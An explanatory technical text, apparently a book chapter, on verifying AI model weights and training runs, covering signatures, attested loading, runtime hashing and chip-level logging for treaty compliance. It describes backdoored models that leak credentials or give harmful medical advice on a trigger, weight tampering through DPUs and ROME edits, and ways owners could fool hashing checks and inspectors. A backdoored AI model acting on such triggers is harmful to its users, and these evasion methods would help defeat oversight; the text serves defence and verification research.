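A large model usually comes as a folder of files. Most of them contain weights, while others contain settings or the vocabulary that the model uses to split text into pieces. To sign the folder, the publisher hashes each file, lists the names and hashes in a manifest, and signs the list:

manifest = name<sub>1</sub>, H(file<sub>1</sub>), name<sub>2</sub>, H(file<sub>2</sub>), …

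signature = Sign(K, manifest)

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a format of this kind in 2025. The recipient checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

The signature commits the publisher to the exact bytes of the files listed in the manifest. If the manifest leaves out a settings file, someone can change that file, and with it the model's answers, without invalidating the signature. The signature also doesn't cover the standing instructions a company gives the model when running it. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) treat the hash of the weights as the model's identity and the hash of those instructions as a separate identity. They add that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model matches the description.

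Anyone can alter a model and sign the result with their own key, so the recipient needs to know which key belongs to the original publisher. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to give Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. When they ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger made it hand over a project's credentials. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes this case and says that Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend confirming a model's origin with a signature before testing its behaviour. They reason that behavioural tests can't establish which file is being tested.

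Legitimate changes also break the match. Many companies compress weights so that a model needs less memory, and the compressed file has a different hash. Someone then has to approve and sign the new version. That approval matters because, according to Microsoft and NVIDIA, compression can weaken a model's safety protections while leaving its performance on ordinary tasks intact.

### Attested loading

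Software on the server normally checks the signature. An operator could skip this check without a remote customer knowing. Attested loading puts a commitment to the weights into the signed report of a confidential virtual machine, which gives the customer evidence of which weights were loaded.

The publisher divides the weights into small blocks and computes the root of a Merkle tree over them. The operator puts this root into the virtual machine's startup configuration, which the processor includes in the launch measurement when the machine starts. A loading program inside the machine checks each block against the root as it reads the block from disk.

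To see the effect with the toy hash function from the earlier examples, suppose the weights consist of four blocks, 11, 24, 35 and 40, and the approved software has a measurement of 20.

h<sub>1</sub> = 3 × 11 + 24 = 57

h<sub>2</sub> = 3 × 35 + 40 = 145, keep 45

root = 3 × 57 + 45 = 216, keep 16

launch measurement = 3 × 20 + 16 = 76

The publisher tells customers to expect 76. If an operator changes the third block from 35 to 36, the root becomes 19.

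| What the operator does | Launch measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the approved weights | 76 | The customer accepts the report, and every block passes |
| Changes a block but keeps the approved root | 76 | The loading program rejects the changed block |
| Changes a block and supplies the new root | 3 × 20 + 19 = 79 | The customer rejects the report |
| Installs a loading program that skips the check, with a software measurement of 22 | 3 × 22 + 16 = 82 | The customer rejects the report |

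The tree is small compared with the weights. With 4-kilobyte blocks and 32-byte hashes, one terabyte of weights needs about 8 gigabytes of hashes, or 0.8%. If each node of the tree covers 128 hashes, four levels are enough.

Tinfoil, a company that runs open-weight models for customers in confidential virtual machines, packs a model's files into a read-only disk image and protects the image with a dm-verity Merkle tree. The tree's root hash is in a configuration file, and the launch measurement covers a hash of that file. The customer's software compares the measurement with a public record of the released version before sending a question.

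The customer has to trust the processor's report, which DDRop and similar attacks can forge. The block check also ends once the loading program has read the data, so it doesn't cover the copy that the program then makes in the GPU's memory.

### What a GPU's own report covers

NVIDIA's server GPUs have supported confidential virtual machines since the H100. Each GPU contains a private key, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. When the virtual machine sends a nonce, the GPU signs a report that identifies the device and contains measurements of its firmware and security settings, including whether its confidential mode is on. A verifier compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA. Some other devices in a server can produce similar evidence. For example, NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* (2025) lists support for a device attestation protocol on the company's ConnectX-7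 and BlueField-3 network devices.

The GPU's report doesn't include the model's weights. The GPU receives them as ordinary data from a program, and NVIDIA has no reference value for weights that another company trained.

In confidential mode, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange and attach authentication codes, so a device between them can't read the weights or alter them unnoticed. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, but its circuits block outside reads and writes to the protected region. The memory chips also share a package with the processor, which makes it hard to insert an interposer between them.

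If both reports are genuine, a customer can combine them to learn which weights an approved program sent to a genuine GPU. The virtual machine's report identifies the loading program and the root of the weights, and the loading program checks the GPU's report before it sends anything. Neither report would change if someone later altered the weights.

### Eclypsium's demonstration

In October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells security products for firmware and hardware, showed the effect of such a change. According to its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), it worked with NVIDIA to demonstrate how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it.

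The researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which greatly increased the probability that the model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. In a second example, the model's answer to a user's question about chest pain was to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

The attack goes through one of two small computers inside the server, the management controller or the data-processing unit (DPU). The DPU handles network traffic, encryption and other tasks for the main processor. It can also read and write the server's memory directly, so an attacker who controls it can change the weights without running any program on the main processor. According to Eclypsium, this takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

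The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach the DPU or the management controller, and certain security settings have to be off. Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform but says that other companies' hardware could have the same problem. Geller (2026) goes further than the two routes in CNN's account, writing in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one hardware component could let attackers change model weights.

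NVIDIA replied that it had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry didn't already know. A spokesperson added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two hardware security experts who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as any other attack through direct memory access.

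NVIDIA and FitzPatrick are right that the method is old. Lyakhov and Michael's *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* had already described bypassing secure boot on an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU and attacking the host's memory from there. The new part is targeting model weights. A model can keep giving fluent answers after its weights are altered, whereas altering a program this way risks crashing it.

If an attacker changes only the copy of the weights in memory, the file on the disk still matches its signature. Error-correcting memory and a TPM report would not detect the change either, just as they don't detect an edited log.

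### Which memory protections block the attack

The main protection against unwanted direct memory access is the IOMMU, which Secure Blink compares to a firewall for system memory. If the IOMMU isn't active, any device that can access memory directly can reach all of it.

When the IOMMU is on and correctly configured, the DPU can write only to the memory that the operating system has assigned to it. If it tries to change weights elsewhere, the write fails and the hardware reports an error. But if the server loads its weights over the network, they may pass through the DPU, which could alter them before they reach the main processor. Attested loading detects such changes because the loading program checks each block after it arrives.

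A confidential virtual machine adds a second barrier. On AMD's processors, for example, the ownership table that restricts the hypervisor also applies to devices, so a DPU can't write to the virtual machine's private pages. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks outside writes to its protected memory.

An attacker may be able to turn some of these protections off first. In an account published by NVIDIA, a security team took over a server's management controller, used it to change the startup settings, and gained access to the host's operating system without a password. Secure boot was off on that server, but the team said an attacker could have turned it off through the controller unless a password protected the firmware settings. A customer therefore needs attestation that covers the relevant settings as well as the software.

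NVIDIA also promotes its BlueField DPU as a place to run security monitoring. In a post about its DOCA security software, the company argues that an attacker who takes over the host can't tamper with security functions on the DPU, because they run separately from the host. A similar argument was made for Copilot, the monitoring card that read a host's memory from outside. NVIDIA's argument holds only while the DPU itself is secure, and in Eclypsium's scenario the attacker controls the DPU, where the monitor would run.

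### Software that edits weights on the GPU

An attacker who can run code in the same program as the model can change the weights without a DPU. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) tested a malicious Python module that rewrites weights in GPU memory. Neither the IOMMU nor the GPU's confidential mode would stop it, because the program that loaded the model has permission to write there.

The module uses Rank-One Model Editing, a method that researchers developed for changing single facts in a language model. A model stores many of its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The edit adds a simple table to one of them:

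new W = W + u v<sup>T</sup>

Here W is the old matrix, and u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x, the output changes by u multiplied by (v · x), where v · x is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and x. If that sum is zero, the output stays the same.

Suppose a matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), questions about chest pain produce the input (1, 0), and questions about football produce (0, 1). Adding uvᵀ, with u = (0, 4) and v = (1, 0), changes the rows to (2, 0) and (4, 3).

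| Question | Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Football | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

Real inputs overlap more than these two, so a real edit can have side effects. But an auditor who asked only about football would miss the edit, while a hash of the matrix would reveal it immediately.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a monitor for this kind of attack. They explain that security tools focused on the main processor miss the attack because the change happens on the GPU. Their sensor links each piece of work the GPU receives to the Python code that requested it. The company is still developing another method, which detects the change in the weights themselves. Stealthium tested the product in its own laboratory, so the results need independent confirmation.

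### Hashing the weights again during use

The most direct way to catch either kind of change is to hash the weights in memory at intervals. The time this takes is

t = S / (r × c)

where S is the size of the weights, r is the speed of one processor core and c is the number of cores that share the work. A Merkle tree makes sharing easy because each core can hash different blocks.

The single-board computer that Carpent and colleagues tested needed about 0.9 seconds for 100 megabytes. At that speed, one terabyte would take two and a half hours. Many server processors are much faster because they have built-in instructions for hashing. The table is based on four assumptions: each server core hashes 2 gigabytes per second, memory supplies the data quickly enough, the checks follow one another without a pause, and an intruder changes one small block and restores it after a minute.

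| Hardware | Time for one terabyte | Chance of catching the change |
|---|---|---|
| Single-board computer | 2.5 hours | 0.7% |
| One server core | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 12% |
| 32 server cores | 16 seconds | 100% |

Continuous hashing would occupy all 32 cores and compete with the model for memory. Running the check once an hour on the same cores would reduce the chance of catching a one-minute change to about 1 in 60. The next check would catch a change that an intruder left in place, but the model could give wrong answers for up to an hour before then.

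Checking random blocks is cheaper. If a fraction f of the blocks has changed and the checker picks k blocks, the chance of finding at least one changed block is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, planted a backdoor in a model by altering about 0.02% of its parameters in a controlled experiment, according to Help Net Security. If the weights were divided into 4-kilobyte blocks and the changes filled 0.02% of them, hashing a random sample of 15,000 blocks, or 61 megabytes, would find an altered block with 95% probability. But one terabyte of weights contains about 244 million blocks, so the same sample would have only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of finding a single altered weight. A change that small can matter, since *GPUHammer* ruined image-recognition models by flipping one bit.

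The checker also needs a reference that matches the weights as loaded. Software often splits the weights among several GPUs, changes their order or converts them to a shorter number format while loading them. The bytes in GPU memory then differ from those in the signed file, even though nobody has tampered with them. One solution is to repeat the approved conversion on a trusted machine and use a hash of the result as the reference.

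The hardest problem is deciding who runs the check. If the operator's own software runs it, an intruder who controls that software can report the expected hash without reading the weights. Suppose the auditor prevents this by sending a new nonce and asking for

H(nonce || weights)

The intruder can't prepare the answer in advance but can keep copies of the original blocks and substitute them for the altered ones during the calculation. For a change to 0.02% of a terabyte, that requires only 200 megabytes of storage.

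The checking program therefore has to run where the intruder can't reach it. It could run inside the attested virtual machine, which would protect it from the host but not from a malicious module in the same machine. A separate DPU could run it if the DPU were secure and had permission to read the weights, but the GPU's confidential mode blocks that access. The GPU's own firmware might be a better place, since it could hash a region of memory on request and put the result in the signed report. NVIDIA's attestation doesn't currently do this for weights.

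### Testing the answers

An auditor with no access to the server can still ask the model questions and compare its answers with those of an approved copy. If a change affects a fraction q of answers, the chance that n random questions reveal it is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If a change affects 1% of answers, a test of 300 questions has a 95% chance of detecting it. A targeted change is much harder to find. If the altered model answers wrongly only when someone asks about chest pain, a test of any length will miss the change unless it includes such a question.

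Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can also produce different outputs for the same input, partly because many systems choose words with some randomness. If 1% of comparisons show a harmless difference, 300 questions will produce about three false alarms, as many as the real change would cause. The auditor would then need repeated samples and a statistical test.

The error rates of backdoor-detection tools depend heavily on how the backdoor was planted. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack that researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida developed against image-recognition models. They changed the weights of at most three neurons, the model's small processing units, so that a trigger in an image produced unusually high values. A malicious circuit in the chip detected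 those values and forced a wrong answer.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Altered model on the malicious chip, with the trigger | Wrong every time in the simplest version |
| Altered model without the malicious chip, with the trigger | Wrong less than 1% of the time |
| Two tools that scan models for backdoors | Found nothing |
| Tools that inspect each input as the model runs | About as accurate as a coin toss |

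The same tools caught an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger almost every time. They failed here because half of the backdoor was in the chip, so the model on its own gave correct answers. If the auditor had the original weights, a hash comparison would reveal the changed neurons but not the circuit.

### Weights that are still in training

Attested loading and repeated hashing both need an approved reference. There isn't one during training, because each step produces new weights. A tiny rounding difference gives a completely different hash, so the hash can't show whether the new weights are close to what they should be.

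The system could record a hash of the weights after every training step. An auditor could later use these hashes to confirm that a saved copy came from step 5,000, but not that the training program had calculated that step correctly. To check the calculation, the auditor would have to repeat the step on another machine, as described earlier, or rely on snapshots taken during training.

The amount of data is also a problem. At the 32-core speed above, hashing a terabyte takes 16 seconds, which may be longer than the training step. A common training method also stores two more numbers for each weight, which it uses to decide how far to move the weight in the next steps. Altering those numbers would corrupt later weights without changing the current ones, so the hash would have to cover the stored numbers too.

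### The proposed secure weight module

Some experts want special hardware to protect weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers to rank the most important work in AI security. Using confidential computing for weights and other key components came fourth, and a tamper-proof secure weight module came eighth.

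The module is still a proposal. Gekker and colleagues say engineers should design and build it to protect weights against theft or misuse. They don't mention overwriting in their short description, but a suitable design could protect against that too. For example, a sealed module could store the weights, do the calculations that use them, and accept only questions from outside. If it had no command for reading the weights and no ordinary command for writing them, an intruder couldn't copy them and a compromised DPU couldn't change them.

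Banks and certificate authorities already use sealed modules to protect cryptographic keys. A key is at most a few kilobytes, whereas a large model needs up to terabytes of fast memory and many GPUs. Either all that equipment must fit inside the sealed boundary, or the module must send weights out to GPUs that need their own protection. The owner also needs a way to install new versions, and whoever controls that process can replace the weights.

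### Approved weights can contain a backdoor

If these checks work, a customer can confirm at any moment that the weights in the GPU match the approved hash, and so knows which model is answering. Otsuka and colleagues stress that such a credential can't guarantee what an AI agent will do.

Someone may have corrupted the model before it was approved. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed stayed roughly the same as the models grew, so in a larger training set the poisoned documents make up a smaller share and are harder to find by sampling.

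Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker's aims. Ordinary performance tests can reveal sabotage fairly easily. A subverted model might misbehave only when two triggers appear together, such as a certain style of program code and the name of a particular company, and the developer's tests may never combine them. If the model passes those tests, the developer signs it and publishes its hash. Every server that loads the backdoored weights then produces a matching report, and a server would fail the check if someone had removed the backdoor from its copy.

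## Could chips keep a record of training that their owner cannot falsify?

A company that publishes a hash of its weights usually wants people to be able to check it, but a government that has agreed to limit AI training may want to hide a run that breaks the agreement. The government owns the chips, employs the administrators and can open any server, so inspectors can't rely on records that it keeps by itself.

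*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a large language model from 2022, proposes a way to check compliance with an agreement on AI training. The agreement might limit the total computation in a training run or forbid certain training data, such as code for exploiting security flaws. Chips would occasionally record evidence of what they were training, the developer would keep a detailed account of each run, and inspectors would check that the two match. Shavit presents this as a high-level design that depends on solving several open problems.

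### Random snapshots of the weights

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into shards, and each chip holds an up-to-date shard during training. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware occasionally pauses the work, copies the shard to storage that the owner controls, and computes the shard's hash. The firmware either keeps the hash in on-chip memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. In the second case, the chip can't resume until the server confirms receipt.

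The owner can still delete or alter the copied shard, but inspectors will later ask for a shard that matches the hash. Failing to produce one counts against the owner, much as missing records would in a financial audit.

The firmware has to take these snapshots at random times, so that the owner can't load harmless weights just before one is due. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. More frequent snapshots would slow training, because a chip pauses for each snapshot and the other chips working on the model may have to wait for it.

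The firmware also has to find the weights, which different training programs put in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests saving a copy of the running program too, so that inspectors can later work out where the weights were. It is harder to tell whether a chip is training a model at all, because the same chips also run other work, such as climate simulations. Until researchers find a reliable test, some chips would have to be exempt.

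### Matching a snapshot to a training transcript

A shard alone doesn't show what data the developer used or how long training lasted. To show this, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals.

To save computation, inspectors choose a few pairs of consecutive copies, repeat only the training between them, and compare the results. This method comes from proof of learning, which researchers proposed in 2021 as a way to show who had trained a model. If W is the copy in the transcript and W′ is the result of the repeated training, inspectors accept the segment when

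‖W − W′‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small allowance for differences between machines.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 10, and each training step moves it halfway toward the next number in the training data. The agreement forbids training on 8, but the developer trains on 4 and then on 8. The chip takes a snapshot at the end.

| Transcript | Weight after the first step | Weight after the second step | Result |
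|---|---|---|---|
| True data: 4, 8 | 7 | 7.5 | Matches the snapshot and reveals the forbidden 8 |
| False data: 4, 6 | 7 | 6.5 | Doesn't match the snapshot |
| False data: 6, 7 | 8 | 7.5 | Matches the snapshot and hides the 8 |

The developer can find the last transcript by working backward from the snapshot. This should be far harder with billions of weights, but Shavit acknowledges that nobody has proved it infeasible. Researchers have found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning checks. A government could also afford to spend more on a forgery than on the training.

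The chip could log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins. An owner who wanted to falsify the record would then have to choose the false data without knowing when the chip will take a snapshot or which weights it will record. This is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model's actions can produce new training data during the run.

An owner might also split a forbidden run into several shorter ones, each within the limit, and claim that each began where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce from a short number called a seed.

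### How many chips inspectors would need to check

Suppose a forbidden run uses m chips and inspectors check each one with probability p. The chance that they check at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>

With p = 0.001 and m = 5,000, the chance is about 99.3%. If the owner has 100,000 chips in total, this requires only about 100 inspections. The chance falls quickly for smaller runs.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Chance of checking at least one |
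|---|---|
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The formula assumes that inspectors choose each chip independently. Suppose they instead pick one of 1,000 data centers at random and check every chip there. Each chip still has a 0.1% chance of inspection, but if the whole run took place in one data center, the chance of catching it is also only 0.1%.

It also assumes that the forgery shows on every chip in the run. If the owner has falsified 4,500 of the 5,000 logs without leaving any sign, only 500 chips can reveal the run, and the chance drops to 39%.

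Even an honest chip may not have taken a snapshot yet. Shavit includes this in the calculation. With an average of f snapshots per day, the chance that a chip takes at least one in T days is

1 − e<sup>−fT</sup>

or about 95% for one snapshot every ten days and a period of 30 days. In the example with 5,000 chips, this lowers the chance of detection only slightly, to 99.1%.

Shavit also calculated how many inspections it would take to detect a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, which would occupy 314 NVIDIA H100 chips for a year at full speed. If the owner has 100,000 chips, each inspection has a 0.3% chance of finding evidence, so a 90% chance of detection requires 771 inspections per year. A worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips would require about 232,000. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors that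 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit. Snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit look like those from a permitted run, so inspectors need time after that point to collect evidence.

### Feasibility ratings and early tools

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how difficult the parts of such a system would be and how long they would take to design and introduce.

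| Part of the system | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcripts kept by data centers | High | Less than 1 year |
| Weight logging on the chips | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Repeating parts of training | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Proving that a transcript is the true one | Medium | 1 to 3 years |
| A data center that both sides trust | Medium | 1 to 6 years |

"Medium" means the work needs some innovation, but fewer than 200 experts could probably do it in a year. The estimates assume political support comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks, and the researchers have low confidence in most of them. They also say it may be impossible to prove that a transcript is the only plausible one for a given set of snapshots. If so, repeating parts of training could show that a transcript is consistent with the logs but not that it is true.

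Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention an early open-source tool that can issue limited certificates of how a chip produced a model. They also describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But they expect current versions of this hardware to be hackable, and many of the other technologies they discuss have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

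### The Merkle Weight Chain

Shavit's snapshots capture a few moments in a training run. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes the Merkle Weight Chain, a record of every step, for models that keep changing their own weights while in use. A firm that reports a significant change to such a model may have to halt it for a new review, which gives the firm a reason to hide changes.

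The chain begins with a hash of the original weights and adds one after each update:

h<sub>0</sub> = H(W<sub>0</sub>)

h<sub>t</sub> = H(W<sub>t</sub> || h<sub>t−1</sub> || H(B<sub>t</sub>))

W<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights after update t, and B<sub>t</sub> for the data used in that update. This is a hash chain like those in tamper-evident logs, and it doesn't contain a Merkle tree despite its name.

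Nagaraj proves that an outside reviewer who holds the original final hash can detect later edits to the history. As in any hash chain, replacing the weights from one step changes every hash after it.

The proof doesn't show that the weights in the chain were the ones the model used.

| What the owner does | Result |
|---|---|
| Replaces old weights and keeps the later hashes | The hashes no longer match the weights |
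| Replaces old weights and recomputes the later hashes | The final hash differs from the reviewer's copy |
| Hashes harmless weights from the start while running a different model | Every check passes |

Checking the chain also requires a lot of data. Each hash covers the full weights, so a reviewer who recomputes the chain needs a copy of them from every step. For a model with 70 billion two-byte weights and 10,000 updates, the copies total 1.4 petabytes, and Nagaraj himself considers it infeasible to store every version. It would be more practical to hash the weights separately and include only that short hash in the chain. The reviewer could then check all the links without the full weights and request the weights for a few randomly chosen steps.

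Nagaraj assumes in the first half of his paper that the firm reports its weights honestly, then drops this assumption and examines six ways to conceal changes. He proves that if reviewers can measure changes in a model's behaviour only to a limited precision, they will always miss some small changes to the weights. The proof doesn't show how large these changes can be. He concludes that continuous records can reduce the need for thorough audits but can't replace them.

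Shavit's design addresses part of this problem by having the firmware, rather than the owner's software, compute the hash directly from the chip's memory. Inspectors then have to trust the firmware.

### Chips missing from the list

Random inspections can't find a training run on chips that inspectors don't know about. Shavit would therefore have an international body track each chip from the factory to its final owner. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips. Inspectors would check a chip's serial number to confirm that its owner hadn't secretly sold it.

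But manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor data centers with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest using people as an independent check, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. These methods need little new technology and can reveal a secret data center as well as a false log. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are to the government that ordered it.

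### Stolen keys and sealed enclosures

An owner who extracts a chip's signing key, as researchers did with AMD's Milan processors, can sign hashes of weights that the chip never held. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so inspectors would examine the chip itself as well as its signed reports. Most physical attacks leave damage that is hard to hide, and tamper-evident packaging would make hiding it even harder.

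Physical inspection is less useful against attacks through software. The Milan attack didn't require opening the processor, so an inspector who checked only the packaging would have found nothing wrong. A central server limits the damage, because a key stolen in June can't change the hashes the server received in May. But the owner can use the key to send false hashes from then on.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger form of protection, a sealed box that holds a GPU or a whole server along with a second, secure processor. This processor could compare the GPU's memory with the work the owner declared. The box would destroy the GPU if someone tried to open it. The researchers think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

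Both sides would have to trust the box and its processor. Baker and colleagues see this as a serious difficulty between rival countries, which don't trust each other's chip designers and factories. They add that engineers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture. If the security features are part of the AI chips, fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of them. A separate monitoring device is easier to replace, and its designers don't have to sacrifice security for the speed that AI chips need.

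### Training that doesn't repeat exactly

Two runs of the same training program can give slightly different weights even if nobody tampers with them, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

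These differences don't affect the snapshot check, because the developer hands over the original shard, which must match its hash exactly. They matter only when inspectors repeat the training, where the allowance ε covers them. A dishonest owner can use the same allowance to hide small changes. Inspectors can keep ε small by repeating short segments, which give the differences less time to grow.

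Some of this variation is avoidable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that finished models can already give exactly repeatable results when the hardware and software are identical and requests are grouped the same way. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. For training, Ma and colleagues showed on a smaller scale that fixing the order of operations makes it possible to compare results directly between machines. Inspectors would still need the same kind of hardware as the owner and a full record of the settings.

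### Checking without revealing the model

The weights and training data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so few developers would give inspectors a full transcript. In Shavit's proposal, the developer first hands over only hashes, then later loads the real data into a small, isolated group of chips that both sides trust. These chips repeat the selected parts of training and report only whether the checks succeeded.

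The two sides then have to agree on a cluster that neither can secretly control. The developer also has to keep many full copies of the weights, each of which may be terabytes in size, until the inspection ends. Shavit argues that developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster by letting the developer prove that a calculation followed the rules without revealing its inputs. Shavit rejected this approach in 2023 because it was too inefficient for the largest models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measures the overhead of such proofs for running models, a limited form of fine-tuning and small-scale training, but not for large-scale training. It also lists seven open problems, including number formats that suit the proofs, and suggests hardware to speed the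 proofs up.

### Monitors outside the chips

Inspectors can also check the owner's account against evidence that doesn't come from the AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that sits on every data connection between a data center and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, who can later demand the matching data to check in a secure facility. By the same calculation as for chip inspections, if the owner has falsified 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

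Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side its own copy of the signals, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The owner can confirm that only hashes leave the building, and the inspectors can check that nobody has altered them. The device also sends data packets on a fixed schedule so the owner can't hide a message in their timing.

It makes a forbidden model harder to get out of the data center, but doesn't stop the owner from training one there. The owner could still hide data in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a center with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building has no other connection, such as a hidden radio transmitter.

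The researchers haven't built the device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single connection at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that a full version is feasible because existing network equipment works at such speeds.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experiment in which a probe on a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 measured the current about 200,000 times per second. A verifier compares these readings with earlier recordings of permitted work. Software on the GPU can't alter the probe's readings directly, but it can change the current by changing what the GPU does.

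Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner could disguise training by running it less efficiently, perhaps at a 20% higher cost. The experiment includes attempts to hide training and a case where the owner secretly trains a model while the verifier makes the reference recording, but it doesn't include an owner who studies the detector and adjusts the disguise to defeat it. A government with much at stake probably would do this.
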